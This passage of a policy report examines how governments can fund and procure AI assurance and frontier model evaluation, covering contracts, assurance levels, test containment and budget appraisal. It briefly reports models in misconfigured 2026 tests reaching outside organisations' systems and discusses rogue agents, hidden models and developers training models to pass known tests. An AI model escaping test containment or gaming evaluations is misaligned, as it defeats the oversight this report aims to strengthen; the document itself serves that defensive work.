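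Compliance firms want to be involved. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, already sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, its chief executive, Desai (2026), wrote about a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asked who audits the AI auditors. The Illinois law gives such firms another reason to prepare, but they may struggle to find staff. The Chicago Tribune opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet.

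So far, frontier capacity has mostly grown outside the compliance market. Donors paid for METR, investors backed Vals and Gray Swan, and Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work. Demand rose sharply in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack and the promises by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those events had little to do with ordinary customers' need for compliance.

Compliance firms will probably still become useful partners, especially for checking records, protecting secrets and testing cybersecurity. They are unlikely to develop expertise in biological weapons or deceptive models unless somebody pays them specifically for it. These predictions could be wrong, because the commercial market began expanding only a few months ago and large firms can hire quickly.

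### Evidence that would change this assessment

Some observations would make spillover look much more likely:

- A certifier such as BSI builds a team to test for dangerous abilities, and pays for most of it with profits from everyday work.
- A frontier developer or a government hires that team for a difficult test, such as one for biological weapons risks.
- The team finds as many planted problems as METR or Apollo does when all of them examine the same model.
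- Accenture fills many of its new frontier jobs with people who previously did everyday assurance, and keeps the team after Anthropic stops paying.

Other observations would count against the idea that the compliance market grows into frontier capacity. If Accenture recruits mainly from METR, AISI and the developers' own safety teams, its investment will move scarce experts between employers and raise their pay, but add few new ones. If certifiers win the contracts for frontier audits and hand all the testing to the same few non-profits, the compliance market will have produced project managers rather than people who can test frontier models.

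The Illinois audits could provide much better evidence from 2028. The published versions of the reports may show which firms carried out the audits and what testing they did. An official could then count how many of the lead auditors came from compliance, how many used their own staff for the technical work, and how many only checked documents. Even a dozen reports would be a larger sample than the seven organisations above, and they would cover nearly the whole market instead of the part that two developers chose to announce.

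## Buying frontier capacity directly

A government that wants a new model tested before release can't wait for compliance firms to learn how to do it. It can employ its own testers, hire outside testers for specific evaluations, support non-profit evaluators, or pay for research that would make deeper audits possible.

| Option | What the money buys | Time to first results | Who usually owns the results | How it tends to fail |
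|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | A permanent team and its computing | A year or more to build the team, then weeks per model | The government | Experts leave for better pay, or developers stop cooperating |
| Contracts | Named tests, tools or reports | Several months | Whoever the contract names | The supplier delivers the agreed test after the risk has changed |
| Grants to non-profits | Staff and research | Several months to a year | The non-profit, which often publishes them | The grant ends and the team breaks up |
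| Research on audit techniques | New ways to check what developers claim | Several years | The researchers, or everyone if they publish | No developer agrees to use them |

AISI has tried all four, though it spends most of its money on the first.

### Testing inside government

Before its break-up, DSIT budgeted £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. If pay grew by 3% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only as much as £55 million in 2026/27.

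The government has since changed course. On 24 October 2026, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This adds 50% to the £240 million planned for the four years. If AISI spends the new money evenly over the last three years, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, about 38 times what the government pays for NPL's Centre for AI Measurement.

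The number of evaluators this funds depends on pay and computing costs. If each specialist costs £200,000 a year including overheads, and half the budget goes on staff, £60 million pays for 150 people and £100 million for 250.

AISI's funding doesn't replace a wider assurance market. DSIT's roadmap describes AISI's work as focused on the security risks of advanced AI and on developers' own evaluations, so the extra £120 million won't help a supermarket find out whether its hiring tool is fair.

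The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both institutes originally had "Safety" in their names. The UK replaced the word with "Security" in February 2025, and the US government dropped it that June. The renaming is a reminder that governments can redirect a public institute at will, though it doesn't prove that the testers' work changed.

### Hiring outsiders for specified tests

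Even a well-funded institute can't employ an expert on every threat. AISI has hired outside suppliers for work in cyber security, biology, chemistry and critical infrastructure. These are three of its contracts:

| Work | Supplier | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a fund for outside tests of dangerous capabilities | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Research and evaluations on cyber security and autonomous AI | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | Awarded July 2025 |
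| Methods for monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure | RAND Europe | £348,959 | January to July 2026 |

The first contract shows how to buy tests quickly. According to Contracts Finder (2025), AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations it ran, and the supplier started on the day of the award. The £2.3 million presumably included money for the evaluators. But the notice is dated October 2025, six months after the contract ended, so outsiders had little chance to question the purchase while it was under way.

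The second contract provides rare evidence on supply. It attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, according to *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice on Find Tender, the government's procurement site. If most of the bidders could do the work, the UK had more willing suppliers in these subjects than customers, but the notice doesn't show how many were qualified. The contract was worth twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million, which could mean that AISI bought more work or that the work cost more than it expected.

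AISI gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. If two bids are equal on social value, one that scores 90 out of 100 for quality and 50 for price beats a cheaper one that scores 70 for quality and 100 for price by four points. These weights protect careful suppliers from being undercut, as long as officials can recognise quality.

In biology, where compliance work builds hardly any expertise, governments have bought evaluations more than once. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works on biological threats, won an evaluation contract from CAISI and then another from the European Commission. The two contracts let it spread the cost of its specialists, but if SecureBio overlooks a danger, both buyers may overlook it too.

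### The European Union's tender

The second contract came from a tender by the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the tender's total value at €9,080,000. The values of the first five lots come from a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, and the sixth lot's value is the total minus those five.

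| Lot | Value | Lead organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Unclear |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group |
| Software for testing AI agents | About €1.1 million | Unclear |

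The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets out a similar order of work for each of the first five lots. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to identify how a model could contribute to harm and what level of risk should cause concern. It then builds new tests for those scenarios and adds suitable public ones. It also writes a standard procedure and reporting template so that the AI Office can compare models. On request, it runs more complex studies, such as the comparison of two groups in the biological weapons example.

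FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads a consortium of six organisations on the first lot. SecureBio provides biology expertise, SaferAI works on risk models, and three subcontractors provide threat analysis and engineering, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of consortium.

The sums are small. Split equally among the six organisations over three years, €1.8 million is €100,000 a year each, enough for perhaps one specialist. The whole tender would pay for three thorough frontier audits at the $3 million each assumed earlier. The AI Office is mainly buying tools and advice for its own staff, with a limited amount of hands-on testing.

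The tender wasn't quick either. Bids were due on 25 August 2025 (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). Work on the sociotechnical lot started in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028 (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026). Several frontier models can come out in five months, so an official who starts a tender when a worrying model appears will get the results too late.

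The winning teams fit the pattern from the previous section. Technopolis is a policy consultancy, and its partners include Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. Skills from everyday assurance seem to carry over reasonably well to sociotechnical risks, but the Commission chose specialists for weapons risks.

The new tests will be "private to the Commission". Keeping the questions private makes sense, because a developer that had seen them could train its model to pass. But other evaluators won't benefit from the publicly funded work. The Commission could publish the general method but not the questions, and lend the full test to other governments or vetted evaluators.

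### Supporting non-profit evaluators

Grants can fund evaluators to look for dangers that officials have not thought to specify in a contract. AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project from a £5 million programme, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The programme could fund 25 projects at the maximum grant.

These grants suit research better than permanent testing teams, because even the largest pays for only about one specialist for a year. The process can also be slow. A notice for the fund on Contracts Finder (2025) gave a closing date of 1 August 2025 and a start date of 1 April 2026.

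Officials who want lasting capacity should fund a non-profit evaluator's general running costs, including security, lawyers and administrators, for several years. In return, the evaluator could agree to keep a set number of staff and test a set number of models each year. The government would have less control over the daily research but could still call on the team when needed.

Unless evaluators are separately given a right of access to the most dangerous systems, the funding may produce skilled people who can study only public chatbots.

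### The four AI Assurance Levels

Access also determines how much an auditor can prove. A buyer who pays for a "frontier audit" could get anything from a few days of testing on the public model to months of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
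|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with much less need to trust the company | Not yet feasible |
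| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to check for deception | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, an auditor could attack the safeguards on a copy of the model and report how often they fail, while assuming that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the results of the developer's failed tests, interview the staff who ran them and find out who can turn the safeguards off.

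At AAL-3, the auditor would want to take records directly from the developer's systems instead of accepting the ones staff selected. At AAL-4, it would have to consider whether the developer was hiding a second, more dangerous model.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to increase with the assurance level. It can include a model's internals, the training process, governance records, staff interviews and how a company divides its computing power between projects. Information about computing power is essential for finding hidden models. The AAL-4 level is very difficult to achieve.

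Suppose a developer has 500,000 AI chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one chip performs 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law, therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.9 × 10²¹) ≈ 26,000 chips

That is only 5% of the developer's chips, so an auditor who can account for 90% of the company's computing can't rule out a secret frontier model. Developers also rent computers from other companies, so the auditor would need reliable records from those companies too.

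An AAL-4 audit would also be hard to organise, because the auditor would need enough trusted people to examine a very large company, and the company would have to let them see nearly everything. The proposed levels still require judgement, so without detailed rules, two auditors could disagree about whether they had seen enough to award AAL-2.

### Research that would make deeper audits possible

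Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and frontier developers to fund an "Auditability R&D and Pilots" portfolio aimed at making AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically possible at a reasonable cost. The most advanced developers would then try out AAL-3 methods, and later AAL-4, with auditors and governments.

One promising technique is to have an AI system analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. Suppose a developer has a million internal messages and 20 of them discuss a safeguard that failed. Reading them all at one message a minute would take about 16,700 hours. An AI system that finds 90% of the relevant messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would pass on 18 relevant messages and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. An auditor could read those in about 17 hours without seeing the other messages.

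The two missed messages could still be the most important, especially if the staff who wrote them chose their words carefully. METR's investigators at OpenAI had similar doubts about their AI agents. The auditor also has to trust the AI reader, which is a problem if the developer built it. Research money could pay for tests that plant messages and measure how many an AI reader misses.

Another useful tool would prove that the model an auditor tested is the one that customers use. Identifying the tested model is easy, because a computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the model's file, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. It is harder to prove that thousands of servers are running a file with that code while the developer regularly updates the software around it.

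Once researchers publish such a technique, every evaluator and government can use it. That makes the research a good use of public money, but it also tempts each government to let another one pay. Several governments could share the cost. They should probably prioritize projects in which a developer has agreed to test the technique, because a method that works only in a university laboratory won't deepen any audits.

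### What to write into the contract

Officials can copy much of a hiring-tool audit contract from other consulting work. Frontier evaluation needs several unusual clauses.

The contract should specify which version of the model the evaluator will get, whether its safeguards will be off, and for how long. The government usually doesn't own the model, so the developer must also sign an access agreement. If the developer provides access three weeks late, a team of six at £800 per person per day spends 15 working days waiting, at a cost of £72,000. Without a clause on delays, the evaluator may have to recover this by shortening the test.

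Evaluators also need somewhere safe to keep methods for defeating safeguards. A small non-profit may not be able to afford a high-security office, but a government could provide one that several contractors share. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Staff vetting should begin before there is a model to test. If security clearance takes three months and a developer offers access three weeks before release, only people who already have clearance will be able to help. A government could keep a list of cleared specialists from different organisations. It should also leave some tasks open to people who can't get clearance, since many good researchers are foreign citizens.

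Containment of the test itself needs its own clause. In 2026, models in misconfigured tests reached the systems of outside organisations. The UK's latest Budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. It is cheaper to prevent them. A contract for testing cyberattacks or autonomous agents could include these conditions:

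- The evaluator blocks internet access by default and allows only the connections that the test needs.
- Before the model starts, somebody who didn't build the test environment tries to break out of it.
- A person watches the test and can stop it immediately.
- The contract names the organisation that must warn any outside victim, the deadline for doing so, and who pays for the damage.

Strict isolation can make a test less realistic. A model that would normally look up a software flaw online may fail without internet access, and the evaluator may underestimate its abilities. A simulated internet can reduce this problem but costs more to build. The evaluator should report what it could not test because of the isolation.

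The evaluator should be free to publish its conclusions, but its test questions may have to stay secret. Brundage and colleagues propose redacted reports for the public and complete ones for the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. A government that pays for an evaluation should insist on the complete version.

The report should also list the changes that would invalidate its conclusions, since an update can make those conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want such findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, which works only if the evaluator has staff ready to retest.

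Paying for each test separately makes it hard to keep evaluation staff. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and one team needs two weeks per model. The team could test all 24 models in a year's 26 two-week periods if the releases were evenly spaced. If releases come at random, two or more models will arrive in about 24% of the periods, which is more than one team can handle. With two teams, the share of periods with too many models falls to about 7%.

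The second team will often have no new model to test, and the contract should pay for the time between models. The team can use it to improve the tests, repeat other evaluators' work and examine updates to older models. If the government pays only for finished reports, the evaluator will lay off the second team or assign it to another client.

### Whether the state should do the testing itself

Brundage and colleagues favour a system of private auditors, including non-profits, partly because governments may lack the technical skill, staff and speed to set high standards alone. Pay makes it harder for governments to recruit. If a developer offers a specialist £400,000 and a government institute can pay only £150,000, the institute has to rely on people who care about public service or want a few years of unusual experience. If a quarter of its 40 best specialists leave each year, it must hire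 ten replacements to stay the same size.

A private evaluator can also work for several governments, as SecureBio does, and can hire or change direction without waiting for a minister's approval. These are good reasons to buy in specialist work, especially when evaluating a threat requires a small team with rare knowledge.

The state has authority over AI developers that private contractors lack. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, and the Commission can require the developer to reduce its risks or restrict access to it. A private evaluator that finds a serious danger has to rely on the developer to act voluntarily.

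Another advantage of government testers is that they can compare a model's abilities with classified information about what terrorists or foreign hackers are trying to do. An outside evaluator may have to guess, or spend weeks on an attack that no real group is considering. But this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the government's testers are any good. AISI has partly addressed this by commissioning an outside review of its risk assessment methods for about £64,000, according to Find a Tender.

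A public institute also has no developers as paying clients, but it can still depend on them. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised £200 million in AI credits to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the £100 million the government is investing, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The Lab's job is to detect and track biological threats, so the conflict of interest is less direct than it would be at AISI. The Lab should still have enough money of its own to keep working if the companies withdraw their credits.

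AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office all combine public staff with private suppliers, so the argument is mostly about which jobs to keep inside government. Public staff should decide which dangers to test for, protect classified information and judge what the results mean for policy. They should also repeat some of the contractors' tests. Without people who can do that, the government can't tell a careful contractor from a careless one, and adding more contractors won't help.

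## Setting a budget and judging whether it worked

UK ministers have justified support for AI assurance partly with a growth forecast. DSIT wrote in the roadmap's foreword that the market could exceed £18.8 billion in value added by 2035 "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". Officials who allocate a budget or defend it afterwards need to know what they can conclude from this forecast.

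### Where the £18.8 billion comes from

DSIT doesn't explain in the roadmap how it calculated the £18.8 billion. It lists an economic analysis of the market among its sources, so the figure may be an optimistic scenario from the work Frontier Economics did for the 2024 survey. In July 2024 a think tank, the Social Market Foundation (2024), estimated a similar figure of over £18 billion a year by 2030, but that forecast is for five years earlier than DSIT's, and the roadmap doesn't cite it.

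The lower forecast, from November 2024, is easier to follow. Frontier Economics assumed the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, reaching £6.53 billion by 2035 "even if many of the current market barriers persist". This is therefore close to a forecast of what would happen without new policy. But in the foreword to the survey, the minister made the £6.53 billion conditional on government action, and the UK government's press release, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, presented it as money to unlock.

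Both forecasts start from £1.01 billion in 2024, so the yearly growth each one implies over 11 years is:

(value in 2035 ÷ £1.01 billion)^(1/11) − 1

| | November 2024 survey | September 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2035 | £6.53 billion | £18.8 billion |
| Multiple of the 2024 market | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Implied growth per year | 18.5% | 30.4% |
| Condition | Past growth continues and many barriers remain | Barriers to AI adoption fall |

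If both forecasts are right, removing barriers to using AI is worth £12.3 billion a year by 2035. But the roadmap's measures, such as a code of ethics for auditors, won't do much about a barrier like a factory's old computers, because they deal with auditors' skills, quality and access to information.

For comparison, the whole UK AI sector produced £11.8 billion of value added in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) reports that cyber security, which the government used as its model for assurance, has reached about £9.1 billion. It was worth nearly £4 billion in 2019, so it has grown by roughly 12% to 15% a year. AI assurance would have to grow twice as fast for 11 years and end up twice as large as cyber security is now. At today's value added per worker, about £80,000, it would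 need some 234,000 people, up from 12,572.

Growth of 30% a year is possible, since the AI sector's value added doubled between 2023 and 2024. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning companies buy more of it as they use more AI. That makes fast growth more plausible but harder to credit to a fund or a laboratory.

### Why a bigger market can be a worse one

In the earlier lemons example, clients would pay £50,000 for an audit they knew was thorough and £12,000 for a superficial one. A market worth £6 million could consist of 120 thorough audits or 500 superficial ones, and the official statistics would look almost the same. The real market also mixes light-touch advice with full audits. DSIT's economic analysis suggests that most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation, and a superficial report may do that as long as nothing goes wrong.

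Good policy can reduce the market's total revenue. Suppose free test sets cut the price of an audit from £20,000 to £10,000, and customers then buy 1,500 audits a year instead of 1,000. More products get checked, but the audit firms' combined revenue falls from £20 million to £15 million.

Frontier risk assessment is too small to noticeably affect the total. If a dozen developers each bought the £5 million assessment from the earlier example, they would spend £60 million, or 0.3% of £18.8 billion. The UK could therefore hit its forecast without any team able to run the biological weapons test.

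### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The UK Treasury's method for judging public spending starts with what the money changed. Its guide to appraising spending proposals, the *Green Book* (2026), distinguishes deadweight, the outcomes that would have happened without the intervention, from additionality, the outcomes that happen because of it. In its example of a proposal to make an industry grow, officials have to allow for the growth that market trends would bring anyway.

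Officials also have to subtract displacement, the business that supported firms take from other firms. The Green Book measures value for UK society as a whole, so a sale that moves from one British firm to another is mostly not a gain.

Suppose the government gives 40 assurance firms £125,000 each, or £5 million in total. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except the 18.5%, which comes from the trend forecast.

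| Step | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| The 40 firms' yearly value added before the grants | £10.0 million |
| Their yearly value added two years later | £18.0 million |
| Gross gain | £8.0 million |
| Deadweight: growth at 18.5% a year without any grant | −£4.0 million |
| Displacement: 40% of the rest, taken from other UK firms | −£1.6 million |
| Additional value per year | £2.4 million |

A minister could announce £8 million of growth when the grants caused only £2.4 million of it. Even £2.4 million may be too high, because a competition tends to pick firms that were already doing well. If the winners would have grown by 25% a year without the grants, the estimate falls to £1.4 million.

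Officials can estimate how much the winners would have grown without a grant by following the applicants that narrowly missed one. If several applications are about equally good, drawing lots between them gives a fairer comparison. Deadweight also depends on the customer. DSIT found that specialist firms already sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, so a subsidised audit for a bank is more likely to replace one the bank would have bought anyway.

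The same subtraction can be used to estimate how many people a grant adds to the field. Suppose a £3.2 million grant pays 16 frontier evaluators for a year, at £200,000 each. Without the grant, donors would have paid for four of them, and another six would have stayed at other evaluation organisations. The grant therefore added six people to the field, at about £533,000 each.

Some useful spending has no measurable value by itself. The Green Book gives the example of a new railway's signalling system, which is worthless without the track and stations. It advises officials not to divide the railway's benefits among its parts. A shared test set is a bit like the signals because it needs auditors who use it and clients who pay them, so officials should compare different ways of building it instead of crediting it with part of the £18.8 billion.

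### Dividing £40 million

Suppose an official has £40 million to spend over four years. The budget split and prices below are illustrative, and most of the prices come from earlier examples.

| Purpose | Budget | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | £8 million | Three test sets at £2 million each, and £2 million to update them |
| Accreditation | £6 million | 50 repeat audits a year at £20,000 each, and £2 million towards small firms' fees |
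| Creating demand | £6 million | Half the price of 400 companies' first audits, and £2 million for staff who write tender requirements and check that companies comply |
| Reserved frontier capacity | £20 million | 25 specialists at £200,000 a year, enough for four teams of six and a coordinator |

The first three rows cover most of what Frontier Economics recommended: more awareness of AI risks, incentives to buy assurance, accreditation, support for research and the formation of consortiums. None of its five policy areas reserves money for frontier work.

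The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) proposed £10 million of seed funding from AISI's budget and £50 million in payments tied to results. Paying for results protects taxpayers if officials can check the result, for instance by planting faults in a system and seeing whether a new tool finds them. It suits small evaluators less well, because they have to cover their costs until they are paid. A frontier team that costs £1.5 million a year and waits two years for its payment has to find £3 million.

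The Green Book also tells officials to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays and to overestimate benefits. If frontier specialists cost 20% more than planned, the £20 million would pay for only 21 of them.

### The same budget under slow and fast AI progress

Suppose that if AI progress is slow, a good test set stays useful for four years and compliance firms have time to learn new skills. Suppose also that if progress is fast, new models make a test set obsolete within a year and the government needs its frontier teams by the end of the second year.

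| Spending | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| General measurement rules, such as sample sizes | Pays | Pays |
| Detailed test sets | Pay | Lose money |
| Repeat audits | Pay | Pay |
| Subsidised first audits | Pay if customers come back | Mostly deadweight, as AI use is rising anyway |
| Checking that companies comply | Pays | Pays |
| Frontier teams | Probably pay, but are idle more often | Pay |

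In the earlier example, a £2 million test set was worth £100,000 to each of 50 firms, or £5 million in total. If that total assumes four years of use, the test set provides £1.25 million of value a year and has to last about 19 months to cover its cost. The Green Book calls this break-even point a switching value. An official who expects a test set to last only a year should pay for a smaller one, or for a method that generates new questions automatically.

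The switching value for the frontier teams is tiny. In the earlier example, a disaster cost society £1 trillion, so spending £20 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by at least 1 in 50,000 over the four years. That is a good reason to have some frontier capacity even under slow progress, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much to have, because nobody can measure such a small change in risk and the same calculation would justify almost any budget.

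A better approach is to decide how many frontier specialists the country needs and look for the cheapest way to get them.

### How much carry-over would change the division

Suppose the target is 25 frontier specialists. The £20 million reserve pays for all of them, but the official could reserve less if some people who join the everyday market also become able to do frontier work.

These assumptions are illustrative too. Each £1 million in the reserve pays for 1.25 specialists for four years. Each £1 million spent on the everyday market adds five assessors who wouldn't otherwise have entered it, and their customers pay their wages. A share *c* of them carries over to frontier work. The reserve *R*, in millions of pounds, then has to satisfy:

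1.25*R* + 5*c*(40 − *R*) = 25

If progress is fast and only a quarter of those who carry over are ready in time, *c* counts for a quarter as much.

| Share that carries over | Reserve needed, slow progress | Reserve needed, fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £20.0 million | £20.0 million |
| 5% | £15.0 million | £18.9 million |
| 10% | £6.7 million | £17.8 million |
| 12.5% | None | £17.1 million |
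| 25% | None | £13.3 million |
| 50% | None | None |

If progress is slow, the best division changes quickly as the share rises. At a share of 5%, the official can move £5 million to the everyday market, and from 12.5% the reserve is unnecessary. If progress is fast, the share hardly affects the best division until it becomes very large.

The evidence on where today's frontier evaluators came from suggests that carry-over is low, so a reserve of £15 million to £20 million looks sensible. The consequences of a wrong estimate also favour a reserve. If the official reserves £20 million and the true carry-over rate is 5%, the everyday market gets 25 fewer assessors under slow progress. If the official reserves nothing because they expect a rate of 12.5%, and the true rate is 1%, the country gets two frontier specialists instead of 25.

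Officials would be more likely to make the second mistake if they confused gross and additional results. Suppose they count ten new assessors per £1 million when five would have entered the market anyway. They would calculate a share of 6.25%, half the true figure, and conclude that the reserve is unnecessary.

The model wrongly treats all specialists as interchangeable. If six of the 25 must be experts in biological weapons and compliance firms train none, the reserve can't fall below £4.8 million. Specialists who carry over from compliance work also need someone to pay for their frontier work. An assessor who could test an AI model's safeguards but spends every week checking shop chatbots adds nothing to frontier capacity.

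The official should commit the frontier money for the full four years, since good specialists won't join a team that may close after one. The everyday money can be more flexible. The official could reasonably commit £10 million of it at the start and divide the other £10 million after two years, once there is some evidence about what worked.

### Indicators that are hard to inflate

The Green Book recommends objectives that describe outcomes, such as safer products, over those that describe outputs, such as published reports. Outputs are easier to count, and the measures in the contract for the Centre for AI Measurement are mostly counts of papers, projects and events. A laboratory can raise these counts by splitting one paper into three or holding another webinar, without improving any audits.

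Counts of firms have similar problems. In the latest yearly figures, the number of UK cyber security firms rose by 20%, but jobs rose by only 3%. A count also depends heavily on the definition. DSIT's 524 suppliers include anyone who sells AI assurance, while Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found 66 UK firms that secure AI systems, and only 14 of them specialise in it.

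Five other measures would tell an official more:

| Indicator | How to measure it | How somebody could still inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between assessors | Pick finished audits at random and pay a second assessor to repeat them | Both assessors follow the same shallow script |
| Serious faults found and fixed | Count a fault only after a retest confirms the repair | Assessors label minor faults as serious |
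| Qualified teams per frontier developer | Count teams that could start within a month, and each person only once | Several bidders list the same experts |
| Time from model access to report | Record the dates for every assessment | Assessors do less testing |
| Share of income from the largest client | Check the accounts, and count free computing and AI credits as income | One client pays through several subsidiaries |

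Any measure of agreement between auditors should allow for chance differences. If two honest auditors test the same hiring tool on separate samples of 4,000 men and 4,000 women, their ratios will differ by more than 0.08 about 4% of the time. An official should therefore expect about two such differences among the 50 repeat audits a year in the example budget, but ten would be a sign of careless work. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated and reproducible audit procedures wherever feasible, which would also make repeat audits cheaper.

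The number of faults auditors find can fall because products have improved or because auditors have stopped looking. Planting known faults in some test systems makes it possible to tell which. If auditors find nine in ten planted faults but few real ones, the products are probably good.

The example budget would give the UK four frontier teams for the dozen developers that the Illinois law probably covers. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the teams can report. If developers give access three weeks before a public release and a report takes five weeks, the results arrive two weeks after the release. Officials should record the wait for access separately, so that evaluators aren't blamed for a developer's delay.

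Officials should collect all of these figures before they spend the money, so that they have something to compare the later results with. Someone other than the grant recipients should do the measuring.

### Warning signs and what to do about them

Publishing some limits in advance, along with the decision each one triggers, can make it harder for officials to give a failing programme one more year. The limits here are illustrative.

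| Warning sign | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a third of companies pay full price for another audit within 18 months of a subsidised one | End the subsidy and spend the money on tender requirements and enforcement |
| More than five of 50 repeat audits differ by more than luck can explain | Stop promoting audits to new customers until the cause is clear, and suspend auditors who did careless work |
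| No outside firm has used a shared test set within a year | Stop updating it and ask assurance firms what they need instead |
| A frontier team has had no access to an unreleased model after six months | Delay further hiring and seek access through contracts or legislation |
| More than half of a team's recruits come from other evaluators | Pay for training and for recruits from universities and industry |
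| Two reports in a row arrive after the model's release | Fund a second team, or agree on a shorter list of tests |
| One developer provides more than 30% of an evaluator's income | Replace some of the fees with public money before giving it more work on that developer's models |

When several signs appear together, the order in which the official responds matters. If audits are unreliable and customers aren't returning, the official should fix the audits first, since recruiting more customers would only spread unreliable audits.

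Good results should lead to decisions too. After two years, the official can count how many of the additional everyday assessors have done paid frontier work and how many planted problems they found. If 10% of these assessors perform as well as the reserved teams and AI progress has been slow, the next budget can include a much smaller reserve.
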